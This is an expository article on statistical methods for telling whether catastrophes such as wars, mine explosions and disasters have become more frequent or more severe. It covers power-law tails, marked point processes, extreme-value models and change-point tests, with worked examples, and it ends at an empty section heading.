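# Telling whether catastrophes have become more frequent or more severe

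## What is the difference between more frequent catastrophes and more severe ones?

Records of wars, epidemics, industrial accidents and terrorist attacks list the date and size of each event. People use these records to judge whether the world is becoming more dangerous, either because catastrophes are more frequent or because the bad ones are getting worse while the frequency stays the same. A rise in frequency shows up in a count of events, but a rise in severity can leave the count unchanged and show up only among the largest events, which are few in any record.

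Insurers have practical reasons to treat frequency and severity separately. Frees's *Frequency and Severity Models*, a textbook chapter for actuaries, uses "frequency" for how often claims arise and "severity" for the amount of a claim. Drivers in a crowded city have more accidents than drivers in open country, but their accidents happen at lower speeds and usually cost less. The difference affects what an insurer pays even when total losses are equal. If a policy has a deductible of 100 per accident, the insurer pays nothing for two losses of 100 but pays 100 for a single loss of 200. Actuaries therefore model the number of claims, and then the size of each claim given that number. They have traditionally assumed that number and size are independent, though Frees points out that modeling them separately does not require this assumption.

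### Events, thresholds and rates

The number and size of events in a record depend on what its compiler counts as one event. The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, who began studying wars statistically in the 1940s, based *The Distribution of Wars in Time* (Richardson, 1944) on a list by Quincy Wright of the University of Chicago. The list gave some of the largest wars both whole and in parts. Richardson mostly used the parts, to make the wars less unequal in size, and counted the First World War as five wars. His choice produced more events, and smaller ones, from the same history.

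A record also needs a threshold, the size an event must reach to count. *War size distribution* (González-Val, 2015) uses two databases with different thresholds. The Correlates of War project requires at least 1,000 battle deaths within twelve months, while the Uppsala Conflict Data Program requires 25. A lower threshold gives a higher count of the same events, so a frequency figure means little unless the threshold is stated. The event rate is the expected number of events per year above a stated minimum size. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) uses 95 wars between states from the Correlates of War data for 1823–2003. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, a rate of about 0.52 a year.

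Richardson's first regularity concerns this rate. Wright's list gave 299 outbreaks of war between 1500 and 1931, or 0.69 a year. If every year has the same large number of occasions for war, each with the same small chance of starting one, the number of outbreaks per year follows the Poisson law, a formula whose only input is the average. It predicts 216 years without an outbreak, 150 with one and 52 with two. Richardson counted 223, 142 and 48, and chance easily explains the differences. The two halves of the period had 143 and 156 outbreaks, so there was no steady drift towards more wars or fewer.

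The fit was worse over periods of several decades. When Richardson divided the period into blocks of 54 years, the quietest (1716–1769) had 16 outbreaks and the busiest (1824–1877) had 54, a difference far too large for a constant rate. The rate had changed from one generation to another, but single years were too short to reveal the change.

### Severity and the heavy tail

Severity is the size of one event, measured in deaths, money or some other unit. A severity distribution gives the share of events that reach each size. Of the 95 wars in Clauset's data, 44 killed fewer than 7,061 soldiers, about a quarter killed 26,625 or more, and the Second World War killed 16,634,907.

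Such a spread indicates a heavy tail, which means that very large values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Human height has no heavy tail. Newman notes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the tallest man on record was 4.8 times the height of the shortest, whereas the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town. Clauset imagines Americans whose heights have the same average as now but a heavy tail. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimeters tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past these people in a line would see long runs of tiny ones and might conclude that giants had died out.

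The commonest model of a heavy tail is the power law, in which

P(severity exceeds x) = (x / minimum)^−α.

The number α is the tail exponent, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Each time the size grows tenfold, the share of events above it falls by a factor of 10^α. With α = 1, a tenth of events are more than ten times the minimum and a hundredth are more than a hundred times the minimum. Newman's fit for American cities of over 40,000 people amounts to α = 1.3, so about one in twenty of them should have more than 400,000. The formula needs a minimum because few real distributions follow a power law all the way down. Even above the minimum, the model remains a hypothesis. According to Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, an analyst can usually say at most that the data are consistent with it.

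Richardson's second regularity was a power law of this kind. He graded deadly quarrels by magnitude, the base-10 logarithm of the number killed, so a war with a million dead has magnitude 6. According to González-Val, Richardson found in work published in 1948 that the number of quarrels fell along a roughly straight line as magnitude rose, for both homicides and wars. The largest events dominate such a record. According to American Scientist's *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (2002), the two World Wars account for about 60 percent of all the deaths Richardson tallied over some 130 years, including murders. Clauset tested both regularities with modern methods and found interstate wars since 1823 consistent with each.

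### The exceedance rate

Frequency and severity meet in the exceedance rate, the expected number of events per year larger than a given size. It equals the event rate times the share of events above that size:

exceedance rate above x = event rate × (x / minimum)^−α.

Suppose two events a year kill at least 1,000 people, and α = 1. A million deaths is a thousand times that minimum, so one event in a thousand exceeds it. The exceedance rate is 2 × 0.001 = 0.002 a year, or on average one such event every 500 years. If events occur independently, any given century has an 18 percent chance of at least one.

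Some published exponents must be converted before they go into this formula. Many authors report the exponent of a power law's density, which describes how common events are at about a given size, rather than the tail exponent α, which describes the share of events above that size. The density exponent is larger than α by exactly one, as Clauset and colleagues show. For interstate wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, Clauset estimates a density exponent of 1.53, with a standard error of 0.07, so α = 0.53. The name given to an exponent doesn't always show which kind it is. González-Val calls his estimate of 1.74, for a wider pool that includes civil and colonial wars, a "Pareto exponent", but his formulas show that it is also a density exponent, so α = 0.74.

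Fifty-one wars in 181 years each caused at least 7,061 battle deaths. With α = 0.53, the formula gives a war larger than the Second World War about once in 220 years, which is the same order of magnitude as the 161 years Clauset derives from a fuller model. Mistakenly using 1.53 for α changes the result to once in half a million years.

### Three kinds of change

Either the event rate or the severity distribution in the formula can change. In the severity distribution, all sizes can grow together, or the balance between small and large events can change. The table gives the effect of each change for the worse.

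| Change | What it alters | Count of all events | Count of the largest events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate shift | How often events occur; severities keep the same distribution | Rises | Rises by the same factor |
| Scale shift | Every severity, by one common factor | Stays the same if the record includes events of every size; rises at a fixed threshold, because smaller events now cross it | Rises |
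| Shape shift | The form of the severity distribution, above all α | Stays the same | Rises, and by a larger factor the larger the size |

Suppose the event rate in the invented record quadruples, from two to eight events a year that kill at least 1,000 people. A million-death event then comes once every 125 years on average. Suppose instead that the rate stays at two a year and α falls from 1 to 0.8. The share of these events that kill at least a million rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 251, so a million-death event comes about once every 126 years on average. In both cases, the chance of at least one such event in a century rises from 18 percent to about 55 percent.

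The two changes coincide only near that size, as the average time between events shows:

| Deaths exceeded | Original record | Event rate × 4 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 months | 6 weeks | 6 months |
| 10,000 | 5 years | 15 months | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 50 years | 12.5 years | 20 years |
| 1,000,000 | 500 years | 125 years | 126 years |
| 10,000,000 | 5,000 years | 1,250 years | 790 years |

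The rate shift increases the expected number of events above a given death toll more than the shape shift does if that toll is below a million, and less if it is higher. Over ten years, an observer would expect 80 events after the rate shift instead of 20, and would be very likely to notice the change. After the shape shift, the observer would still expect 20 events, but about three of them would exceed 10,000 deaths instead of two. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, so a shape shift may take far longer to establish.

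The typical event would give little warning either. In a power law, the median severity is 2^(1/α) times the minimum, so the fall in α raises the median only from 2,000 deaths to about 2,400.

Scale shifts can be mistaken for either of the other two changes. Inflation is a common example. Frees writes that actuaries usually assume inflation doesn't affect how often losses occur but increases their size proportionally. But if a record lists every loss above a fixed sum, inflation pushes some losses above that threshold that would once have fallen below it, so the count rises.

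If event sizes follow a power law, an increase in severity can look exactly like an increase in frequency. Newman shows that a power law is the only distribution with the same shape at every scale. Suppose the invented record's power law continues some way below 1,000 deaths, and every event becomes four times as deadly. Then eight events a year pass the threshold, α is still 1, and a million-death event comes once in 125 years, just as if the rate had quadrupled. To tell the two changes apart, someone would need data on the smaller events or would have to know that 1,000 was the true lower limit. If it was, the count would stay at two a year and the smallest event would kill 4,000.

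Insurers do something close to tracking average severity when they use the traditional formula that Frees (2010) quotes, in which the cost of claims equals frequency times severity. But a power law with α of 1 or less has no finite average. The average of the recorded events can still be calculated, but Newman explains that it depends so heavily on the largest of them that it is a poor guide to what another sample would give. α is 1 or less in the invented record and in the estimates for wars.

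A real catastrophe cannot kill more people than are alive. If the maximum is eight billion deaths, the original record implies an average of about 34,000 deaths a year. Quadrupling the rate of events raises this average to 135,000. Lowering α to 0.8 raises it to 232,000, even though both changes have about the same effect on how often an event kills at least a million people.

Those averages come largely from events bigger than any on record, so they hold only if the power law continues that far. González-Val could not reject a log-normal distribution for the sizes of wars, and under a log-normal distribution the probability of larger wars eventually falls faster than under any power law.

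## How does a marked point process describe frequency and severity separately?

An analyst testing whether the event rate or the severity distribution has changed needs a model in which each can change over time without the other. Analysts usually choose a marked point process, a random model of events in time in which each event has a measured attribute, called its mark. Rasmussen (2018), in *Lecture Notes*, gives the examples of earthquakes marked by magnitude and accidents marked by insurance claims. In a record of catastrophes, the mark is the severity.

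### Times first, then severities

The intensity λ(t) is the rate at which events are expected to occur at time t, so the expected number in a very short interval of length dt around t is λ(t)dt. The interstate wars in Clauset's data began at a rate of about 0.52 a year, so under a constant intensity each week has about a 1 percent chance of a new war. The intensity can also rise, fall or vary with the seasons. As long as it does not depend on earlier events, the events form a Poisson process, the kind of model Richardson fitted to his yearly counts.

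Each event then receives a severity x, drawn from a density f(x|t) that describes how common each size is among events at time t. For a power law with minimum m,

f(x|t) = (α/m) × (x/m)^−(α+1),

where α may itself change with t.

The product λ(t)f(x|t) is the joint intensity, the rate at which events of about size x occur at time t. Adding it up over all sizes above x gives the exceedance rate, λ(t) × (x/m)^−α, which can now change over time. A rate shift is a change in λ(t), while scale and shape shifts are changes in f.

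### Why the likelihood splits

To fit the model, an analyst looks for the parameter values that make the actual record most probable. The likelihood is that probability (strictly, a probability density) as a function of the parameters. Rasmussen derives it by going through the record in order. He takes the density for the time of the first event, multiplies it by the density of that event's mark, then by the density for the time of the second event given everything before it, and so on. The last factor is the probability that nothing more happens before the record ends at time T. Taking logarithms gives

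log L = [ Σ log λ(tᵢ) − ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt ] + Σ log f(xᵢ|tᵢ).

The part in brackets measures how well the intensity fits the event times. Its sum grows when the intensity is high at the times events happened. The integral is the expected number of events. Without subtracting it, raising the intensity everywhere would always improve the fit. The last sum measures how well the severity distribution fits the recorded sizes.

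If λ and f share no parameters and λ does not depend on past severities, the bracket depends only on the parameters of λ and the last sum only on those of f, so the analyst can maximize each part separately. *ldmppr* (2026), which describes a package for the statistical language R, uses this property to fit the times and places of events by maximum likelihood and their marks by machine learning.

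With a constant rate and n events, the bracket reduces to n log λ − λT, which contains neither the severities nor the dates. If every death toll in the record were replaced with a different one, the estimated rate would still be n/T. Once n is known, the severities are n draws from f, and they give the same estimate of α whether they accumulated over ten years or a hundred. The count therefore carries no information about the severity distribution, so under these assumptions a count that has stayed level for decades is compatible with any change in α.

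### How precisely n events determine each number

An estimate is more precise when the log-likelihood curves more sharply at its peak. For the rate λ, the slope of n log λ − λT is n/λ − T, which is zero at λ = n/T. The second derivative is −n/λ², so in large samples the standard error is 1/√(n/λ²), or λ/√n.

For a power law, the severity part of the log-likelihood is

n log α − α Σ log(xᵢ/m),

plus terms that do not contain α. This is the same expression as before, with α in place of λ and the sum of the log severities in place of T. The estimate of α is therefore n/Σ log(xᵢ/m), and its standard error is α/√n. Both the rate and the exponent have a relative standard error of about 1/√n, which is 32 percent with 10 events and 10 percent with 100.

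The formulas match because both problems involve estimating the rate of an exponential distribution. The gaps between events in a Poisson process are exponentially distributed with rate λ. If severity follows a power law, the logarithm of severity divided by its minimum is exponentially distributed with rate α. *Linear Regression for Power Law Distribution Fitting* (2023) gives the same large-sample variance for the exponent, α²/n in the notation used here.

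Fifty-one wars in 181 years give a rate of 0.28 a year with a standard error of 0.04, and α is 0.53 with a standard error of 0.07. Each has a relative error of about 14 percent. Severity can look much better measured in papers that quote the density exponent, which is 1.53 here, because the same standard error of 0.07 is less than 5 percent of it. The standard error formula of Clauset and colleagues corrects for this by subtracting one from the density exponent before dividing by √n.

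The estimated exponent is somewhat less precise in small samples. *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) gives its exact standard deviation as α/((1 − 1/n)√(n − 2)). With 10 events, that is 39 percent of α, compared with 32 percent under the approximation α/√n.

Even when the rate and α are estimated with equal relative precision, a change in one can be easier to detect than a change in the other. With 20 events, both estimates have a relative standard error of about 22 percent, which is small compared with a fourfold rise in the rate but larger than the 20 percent fall in α from 1 to 0.8.

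### Separability

Separability means the severity distribution does not depend on when or how often events occur. The density f(x|t) becomes f(x), and the joint intensity becomes λ(t)f(x).

Separability requires more than a likelihood that factorizes into times and marks. *Flexible marked spatio-temporal point processes with applications to event sequences* (2021), a paper on football matches, points out that the likelihood of a marked point process always factorizes this way, whereas separability restricts the model itself. In *A General Marked Point Process Framework For Self-Exciting Network Evolution* (2025), the likelihood has one term for marks and another for the rate of events, but the model is not separable because both terms can depend on the same history.

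The process remains separable after a rate shift, but not after a scale shift or shape shift partway through a record, because f then depends on t. The analyst may still be able to fit the two parts separately. A change in severity over time is therefore one kind of departure from separability, and statisticians have developed formal tests for such departures.

A good fit to a power law does not replace those tests. Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard found that the severities of terrorist attacks closely follow a power law, and they treated the attacks as independent draws from a single distribution. Schoenberg (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, considered this assumption reasonable but noted that severities could follow a power law closely even if the attacks were not independent. He expected attacks to cluster in time,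 as earthquakes do, and suggested testing whether their severities were separable from their times and places.

### When severities and times affect each other

Large earthquakes cause aftershocks, so their size affects how many events follow. Seismologists describe this with the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, or ETAS. It belongs to the family of self-exciting processes, in which each event temporarily raises the intensity. If x is an event's size as a multiple of the minimum, a simple version is

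λ(t) = ν + Σ A xᵢ^b e^(−c(t − tᵢ)),

where the sum covers all past events. The constant ν is the rate of background events, which no earlier event triggered. A and b determine how much an event of a given size raises the intensity, and c determines how quickly the effect fades. Rasmussen writes the model in terms of magnitudes with an exponential distribution. Because magnitude is a logarithm of size, this is equivalent to a power law for the sizes themselves.

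In this model, a change in the shape parameter α can raise the number of events. Suppose there is one background event a year, an event of the minimum size triggers 0.25 events on average, and an event a hundred times larger triggers 2.5 (so b = 0.5). With α = 1, the average event triggers 0.5 events, and those can trigger more. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (Reinhart, 2017) gives the expected size of a whole cluster as 1/(1 − k), where k is the average number of events that each event triggers directly. With k = 0.5, clusters average two events, so there are two events a year in total. If α falls to 0.8, large events become more common and the average event triggers two-thirds of an event. Clusters then average three events, so the total rises to three a year, although neither the background rate nor the triggering rule has changed.

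The likelihood of this model still splits into a part for times and a part for severities, but the part for times now includes the severities of past events. Because the rate depends on those severities, a rise in the count may result from a change in severity. In Rasmussen's terms, the marks are "unpredictable", because the past does not affect an earthquake's magnitude, but they are not "independent", because the magnitude affects the rate of later earthquakes.

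ETAS also makes the simplifying assumption that a larger earthquake triggers more aftershocks but that its size does not affect how long they take to arrive. *Bayesian Nonparametric Marked Hawkes Processes for Earthquake Modeling* (2025) criticizes this assumption as restrictive and develops a more flexible model.

Researchers have also applied self-exciting models to human violence and disease. Reinhart's review covers crime and epidemics and cites work on terrorist attacks, and *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes* (2020) applies the models to mass shootings. Researchers need to test with data whether larger events of these kinds trigger more successors.

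Rasmussen's general model also allows the severity distribution to depend on the times of past events, including the time since the last one. Suppose strain builds up steadily along a fault and each earthquake releases all of it, so that severity is proportional to the time since the previous event. Doubling the event rate then halves the average gap between events, and so halves the average severity. An analyst would find an upward shift in rate and a downward shift in scale, but both would have the same cause, and the average yearly total would be unchanged.

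Sometimes a common cause drives both frequency and severity. When banks estimate their losses from fraud, system failures and similar events, the standard method treats the number of losses and their sizes as independent. *Bayesian Extreme Value Theory with Hawkes-AR-Gumbel Dependence for Extreme CVaR Estimation* (Ballesteros Gómez, Garrido-Merchán and Pérez-Velasco, 2026) considers what happens if a crisis increases both. In its simplest model with dependence, each year has a stress level that raises the expected number of losses and the scale of each loss, while the heaviness of the tail stays constant.

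For a given stress level, the number of losses and their sizes are independent. But nobody observes the stress level, so the likelihood averages over its possible values. An average of products is generally not the product of the averages, so the likelihood no longer splits into separate factors for frequency and severity. A year with many losses was probably a stressful one, so the number of losses is evidence about their sizes.

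Ballesteros Gómez and colleagues used simulation to measure the error from ignoring this link. The standard method underestimated the average loss in the worst one in 20,000 years by about 40 percent. The size of that error depends on how they built dependence into the simulated data, which came from their own most elaborate model and not from a bank's records. In that model, crises persist from year to year, losses trigger further losses, and an extreme shock to frequency has a 59 percent chance of coinciding with an extreme shock to severity.

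### The version for extreme events

An analyst interested in the largest events can set a high threshold u and ignore everything below it. The number of events above u in a year follows a Poisson distribution with mean λᵤ, and their sizes follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(severity exceeds x, given that it exceeds u) = (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ).

Here σ is a scale parameter and γ is the extreme value index, which equals 1/α for a heavy tail. The formula becomes accurate as the threshold rises for a very wide class of distributions, whatever their shape below the threshold. It reduces to the pure power law when σ = γu. The tail is exponential when γ = 0, and severity has a maximum when γ is negative.

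The likelihood again splits into a product, which Sharkey and Tawn (2016), in *A Poisson process reparameterisation for Bayesian inference for extremes*, write as the Poisson probability of the count times the joint density of the sizes. σ and γ describe only events above the threshold, so an analyst who lets them vary over time must also decide whether λᵤ varies. *Non-stationary time series attribution for heatwaves over Europe* (2026) makes this point about heatwaves and models the chance of passing the threshold separately.

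λᵤ also applies only to its own threshold. Pacifici, Padoan and Mysiak (2025), in *Predicting hazards of climate extremes*, examined 4,055 records of losses and deaths from floods, storms and extreme temperatures in the European Union between 1980 and 2023. The yearly number of extreme losses was fairly stable, while the number of all recorded loss events rose. They attribute the rise to better reporting and public awareness as well as to more small and medium losses. With a low threshold, an analyst would find a rate shift in these data, and with a high one would find little or none.

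Another way of writing the same model describes the largest event of each year. It has a location μ, which is roughly a typical yearly maximum, a scale s for the spread of the maxima, and the same γ. Dell'Aira, Cancelliere and Meier (2025), in *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion*, give the conversion:

λᵤ = (1 + γ(u − μ)/s)^(−1/γ)

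σ = s + γ(u − μ).

Sharkey and Tawn explain that the parameters of this version do not depend on the threshold, which is convenient when modelling how they vary with time or climate. But the rate of events now depends on all three parameters, so a trend in one of them can change both frequency and severity.

The invented record from earlier, with two events a year above 1,000 deaths and α = 1, has location μ = 2,000 and scale s = 2,000. If the event rate quadruples and nothing else changes, both rise to 8,000, even though events are no more severe than before. They rise because the worst of eight events in a year is likely to be larger than the worst of two.

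The number of events above the threshold can also fall while both location and scale rise. In one of Dell'Aira and colleagues' hypothetical examples, the threshold is 100 and γ is 0.03. Over 15 years, the location rises from 152 to 163 and the scale from 33 to 70. The number of events above the threshold falls from 5 a year to 2.5, but by the formula, events above 300 go from about one in 66 years to about one in 7. This happens because the threshold is below the typical yearly maximum, so a wider spread puts more yearly maxima below the threshold as well as more far above it. An analyst who reported only that location and scale were rising would miss both the fall in the count and the increase in the largest events.

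*On tail trend detection* (2011) also finds trends in the scale parameter difficult to interpret. Estimation is harder too, because errors in the three parameters are strongly correlated. Sharkey and Tawn simulated 300 extreme events and fitted this version of the model with a standard sampling algorithm. A run of 45,000 steps gave only as much information about the location parameter as 24 independent draws. When they rescaled the model to make its parameters less correlated, the figure rose to 7,459. An analyst can fit either version and convert the result back to λᵤ, σ and γ to see what has changed above the threshold.

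### Why yearly totals are not enough

Some records give only the total loss for each year. The standard model for such a total is the compound Poisson sum,

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N,

where N is a Poisson number of events with mean λ, and the severities X are independent draws from one distribution. If that distribution has a finite average, the expected total is λ times the average severity. Doubling the rate doubles the expected total, and so does doubling every severity. A single year's total says even less, since 40,000 deaths could come from eight events with 5,000 deaths each or from two with 20,000.

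Exceptionally bad years do not show whether events have become more frequent or more severe. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) explains that when a sum of heavy-tailed terms is extremely large, it is almost always because one term is. The chance that a year's total exceeds some very high level s is therefore close to λ × (s/m)^−α, the rate of single events above s. In the invented record, a total above a million deaths becomes about four times as likely whether the event rate quadruples or α falls to 0.8.

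A long enough run of totals does contain more information. For instance, a Poisson process that averages two events a year leaves about one year in seven with no events, while one that averages eight leaves only about one in 3,000. Statisticians call estimating the severity distribution from totals "decompounding", and *A kernel type nonparametric density estimator for decompounding* (2007) mentions insurance claims as a possible use. *Decompounding discrete distributions* (2019) proves that, when severities are whole numbers, one method's estimates of the rate and the severity distribution converge on the true ones as the number of totals grows.

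But the proof requires the rate and the severity distribution to stay constant over the whole period, and someone looking for a change cannot assume that. Splitting 50 years of data in half to look for a change leaves only 25 annual totals on each side from which to estimate a rate and a whole distribution.

Totals over shorter periods are much more useful. *Efficient nonparametric inference for discretely observed compound Poisson processes* (2015) notes that when few events are expected in each period, most events are the only one in their period, so little decompounding is needed. At an average of two events a year, 59 percent of yearly totals combine two or more events, but only about one weekly total in 1,400 does.

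## How is each kind of change tested?

### Counting events in two periods

A test for a rate shift needs only the dates of the events. The simplest one divides the record into two periods and compares the counts. If events follow a Poisson process with a constant rate, each is equally likely to fall at any moment of the record, wherever the others fall. Given the total n, the number in the second period then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The chance that any one event falls in the second period is

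p = T₂/(T₁ + T₂),

where T₁ and T₂ are the lengths of the two periods. The rate does not appear in this formula, so the analyst does not need to know it.

Statisticians often illustrate such tests with explosions in British coal mines. R Documentation's *coal* describes a list of the dates of 191 explosions that each killed at least ten people between March 1851 and March 1962. *British Coal Mine Disasters* gives the count for each year. The first half of these 112 years had 141 explosions and the second half had 50. If the rate were constant, the expected number in each half would be 95.5, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)) = 6.9. The second half's count is 6.6 standard deviations below that, and the binomial probability of a count that low is less than one in ten billion.

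The test is valid only if the analyst chooses the dividing date without looking at the counts. Even a constant rate produces busy and quiet stretches, so someone who finds where the counts drop and then tests for a change there will report too many changes.

### When the date of the change is unknown

An analyst who doesn't know when the rate changed can try every possible date and correct for having tried so many. For each date, the likelihood ratio measures how much better two rates fit than one. At the best estimate of a constant rate, n/T, the log-likelihood is n ln(n/T) − n. With n₁ events before the date and n₂ after it, twice the gain from using two rates is

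LR = 2[n₁ ln(n₁/T₁) + n₂ ln(n₂/T₂) − n ln(n/T)].

When nothing has changed, the LR for a single date fixed in advance exceeds 3.84 about 5 percent of the time. The largest LR across many dates exceeds 3.84 far more often. *A Log-Linear Model for a Poisson Process Change Point* (Loader, 1992) notes that standard large-sample theory does not hold for this test, and uses other approximations to find its significance level. The theory fails because the date of change has no meaning if the rate never changed. A crude but safe correction divides the 5 percent by the number of dates tried. For the 111 year-ends in the coal series, this raises the cut-off from 3.84 to about 12.

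The largest value for the coal series is 70, at the end of 1891. Explosions averaged 3.1 a year up to then and 0.9 afterwards, a fall by a factor of 3.4. The date is less certain than the fall, since every year-end from 1886 to 1893 gives a value of at least 66. *Asymptotic Inference for a Change-Point Poisson Process* (Akman and Raftery, 1986) develops interval estimates for the date and both rates, which show this kind of uncertainty.

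Another approach adds up the gaps between events. Galeano (2004), in *Use of cumulative sums for detection of changepoints in the rate parameter*, compares the share of the time that has passed by the i-th event with the share of events that have occurred:

Dᵢ = √n (xᵢ/xₙ − i/n),

where xᵢ is the time from the start of the record to the i-th event. With a constant rate, the two shares stay close together. If the rate falls, the early events use up less than their share of the time, and Dᵢ becomes strongly negative around the date of the change. The test rejects a constant rate at the 5 percent level if the largest absolute value exceeds 1.36, a cut-off that already allows for the search over dates. In the coal series, the largest value is just over 4.

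A test's chance of finding a change depends on where in the record the change occurs. Galeano simulated records of 100 events in which the rate doubled. The test found a change in 85 percent of the records when the rate doubled after the 50th event, but in about 43 percent when it doubled after the 25th.

A record may also contain more than one change. Galeano's procedure splits the record at the first change it finds and then tests each part again, with a stricter cut-off at each step. *Product Partition Dynamic Generalized Linear Models* (2021) reports that most studies of the coal series find two changes, one between 1885 and 1895 and the other around 1945. *Hidden Markov Model Applications in Change-Point Analysis* (2012) puts them at 1886 and 1947. Splitting the series at the year-ends that give the largest LR produces three periods:

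| Period | Years | Explosions | Explosions per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1851–1891 | 41 | 127 | 3.10 |
| 1892–1947 | 56 | 60 | 1.07 |
| 1948–1962 | 15 | 4 | 0.27 |

The evidence for the second change is much weaker. Within the years after 1891, LR peaks at 11, slightly below the crude cut-off for that many dates. A more exact correction would lower the cut-off, and the change might then be significant.

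These methods return a date even if the rate fell gradually. *Locally adaptive smoothing with Markov random fields and shrinkage priors* (2015) notes that some researchers have fitted smooth curves to the coal series and others sudden jumps. *Scalable Gaussian Processes for Characterizing Multidimensional Change Surfaces* (2015) estimates that most of the change took 11.3 years. Its model located the change around the time of the Coal Mines Regulation Act of 1887, which limited child labor and set rules for inspection and construction, even though the model had no information about the Act. *Fast and scalable non-parametric Bayesian inference for Poisson point processes* (2018) mentions other proposed causes, including falling labor productivity and the founding of the Miners' Federation in 1889. A test on the dates alone can't distinguish between causes that came within a few years of each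 other.

### Clustered events and changing exposure

The binomial test assumes that events are independent. If one event can trigger another, or if some years are more dangerous than others, yearly counts vary more than they would in a Poisson process. Statisticians call this overdispersion and measure it by dividing the variance of the counts by their mean. This ratio is 1 for a Poisson process. A common correction divides the test's z value (how many standard deviations the observed count is from the expected count) by the square root of the ratio.

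If two periods of equal length have 38 and 62 events, the uncorrected z is 2.4, which is significant at the 5 percent level. If the events all came in pairs, the record would contain only 50 independent occurrences and the variance would be twice the mean. The corrected z would then be 1.7, which is not significant.

A change in the rate also spreads out the counts, so an analyst should estimate the variance-to-mean ratio within each period. The ratio is 1.6 over the whole coal series, but it falls to 1.05 when each yearly count is compared with the average for its own period, before or after 1891. The explosions therefore show almost no clustering from year to year beyond the change in rate.

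In *A multiple filter test for the detection of rate changes*, Messer, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) avoid the Poisson assumption in another way. At each moment, they compare the number of events in equal windows just before and just after it. They divide the difference by a standard deviation estimated from the gaps between events in those windows, so the gaps can be more or less regular than in a Poisson process. They use windows of several lengths because short windows reveal brief changes and long ones reveal small but lasting changes. They designed the test for recordings of nerve cells firing, and in more than 70 percent of the recordings where they found a changing rate, different window lengths detected different changes. The method still assumes that successive gaps are independent, which is untrue of aftershocks. For events that trigger others, an analyst can fit a self-exciting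 model and test whether its background rate has changed.

The rate may also change because there are more opportunities for events to occur. Analysts call the quantity that measures these opportunities exposure, and examples include reactor-years, miles driven and population. To test the rate per unit of exposure, the analyst replaces the lengths of the periods with their exposures E₁ and E₂:

p = E₂/(E₁ + E₂).

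If the second half of the coal series had contained twice as many miner-years of work as the first, p would be two-thirds and the expected count would be 127 explosions instead of 95.5. The 50 that occurred would then mean an even larger fall in risk. *Fast and scalable non-parametric Bayesian inference for Poisson point processes* notes that a more precise analysis of the coal data would adjust for the size of the industry, and that neither it nor the studies it discusses make this adjustment.

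The same paper estimates that the rate of mass shootings in the United States rose about fourfold between 1982 and 2018, based on 85 attacks that each killed at least four people. The population grew from 232 million to 327 million over those years. Dividing by population reduces the increase to a factor of about 2.8, so population growth explains only part of the rise.

### The deaths missing from the coal series

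Most analyses of the coal series ignore how many people each explosion killed. The dataset in R Documentation contains only the dates. *Objective Bayesian Analysis for Change Point Problems* (2017) describes the series as the yearly number of deaths, which appears to be a mistake. The paper's prior assumes an average of about two a year, which is reasonable for explosions but not for deaths, because each explosion killed at least ten people.

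The deadliest explosion in British mining happened at Senghenydd in Wales in 1913, more than twenty years after the rate of explosions had fallen. It killed 439 people, according to *An ICT based solution to make mines safer* (2010). The yearly count for 1913 was one explosion, the same as for 1912 and 1914.

*Mixture Modeling for Marked Poisson Processes* (2010) fits two models in which the expected number of deaths per explosion can vary over time. The better-fitting model shows a peak around the First World War, while the other does not. But only five explosions occurred between 1911 and 1920, and Senghenydd alone adds 88 deaths to their average. The paper uses the data to demonstrate a method and does not test whether the severity distribution changed.

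### Comparing tail exponents in two periods

The maximum-likelihood exponent of a power law, n/Σ ln(xᵢ/m), is the reciprocal of the average log severity relative to the minimum, so testing for a shape shift means testing whether this average has changed. With standard errors of α/√n, the z value for two periods is

z = (α₁ − α₂)/√(α₁²/n₁ + α₂²/n₂).

Suppose the invented record of two events a year covers 50 years before a possible change and 50 years after it, with 100 events in each period. If the estimates of α are 1.0 and 0.8, their standard errors are 0.10 and 0.08, and z = 0.2/0.128, or about 1.6. If α had not changed, a difference at least this large would occur about 12 percent of the time, so the difference is not significant at the 5 percent level.

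The same calculation shows roughly how large a change a test of the coal explosions could detect. If deaths per explosion followed a power law from ten deaths upwards, the test would find a significant worsening only if the estimate of α fell by about a quarter between the 127 explosions before the end of 1891 and the 64 after it.

### The Hill estimator

When only the tail follows a power law, analysts often use the Hill estimator, which the statistician Bruce Hill published in 1975. It uses only the k largest events and takes the next largest as the minimum:

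1/α = (1/k) Σ ln(Xᵢ/Xₖ₊₁),

where X₁ is the largest event, X₂ the second largest, and so on. Suppose the five largest events in a record killed 12,000, 5,000, 3,000, 2,000 and 1,200 people, and the sixth killed 1,000. The logarithms of the five ratios are 2.48, 1.61, 1.10, 0.69 and 0.18. Their average is 1.21, so the estimate of α is 0.82. Its standard error is α/√k, or 0.37, which is too large for most purposes.

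A larger k reduces the standard error but includes smaller events that may not follow the power law. Consider 1,000 events for which the chance of more than x deaths is 1/(1 + x/1,000). This distribution has a tail exponent of exactly 1 but approaches a power law only at large sizes. With the 500 largest events, the Hill estimate centers on 0.72, well below the true value, with a standard error of only about 0.03. With the 100 largest, it centers on about 0.95 with a standard error near 0.1. Using only the ten largest would remove most of the remaining bias, but the standard error would be about 0.3.

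Analysts often calculate the estimate for many values of k and look for a range where it stays roughly level. When they compare two periods, they should also check that the conclusion holds across that range. A small k makes the comparison much weaker. If only the 20 largest of the 100 events on each side of the invented record are usable, estimates of 1.0 and 0.8 give a z of about 0.7.

### A change in the exponent at an unknown date

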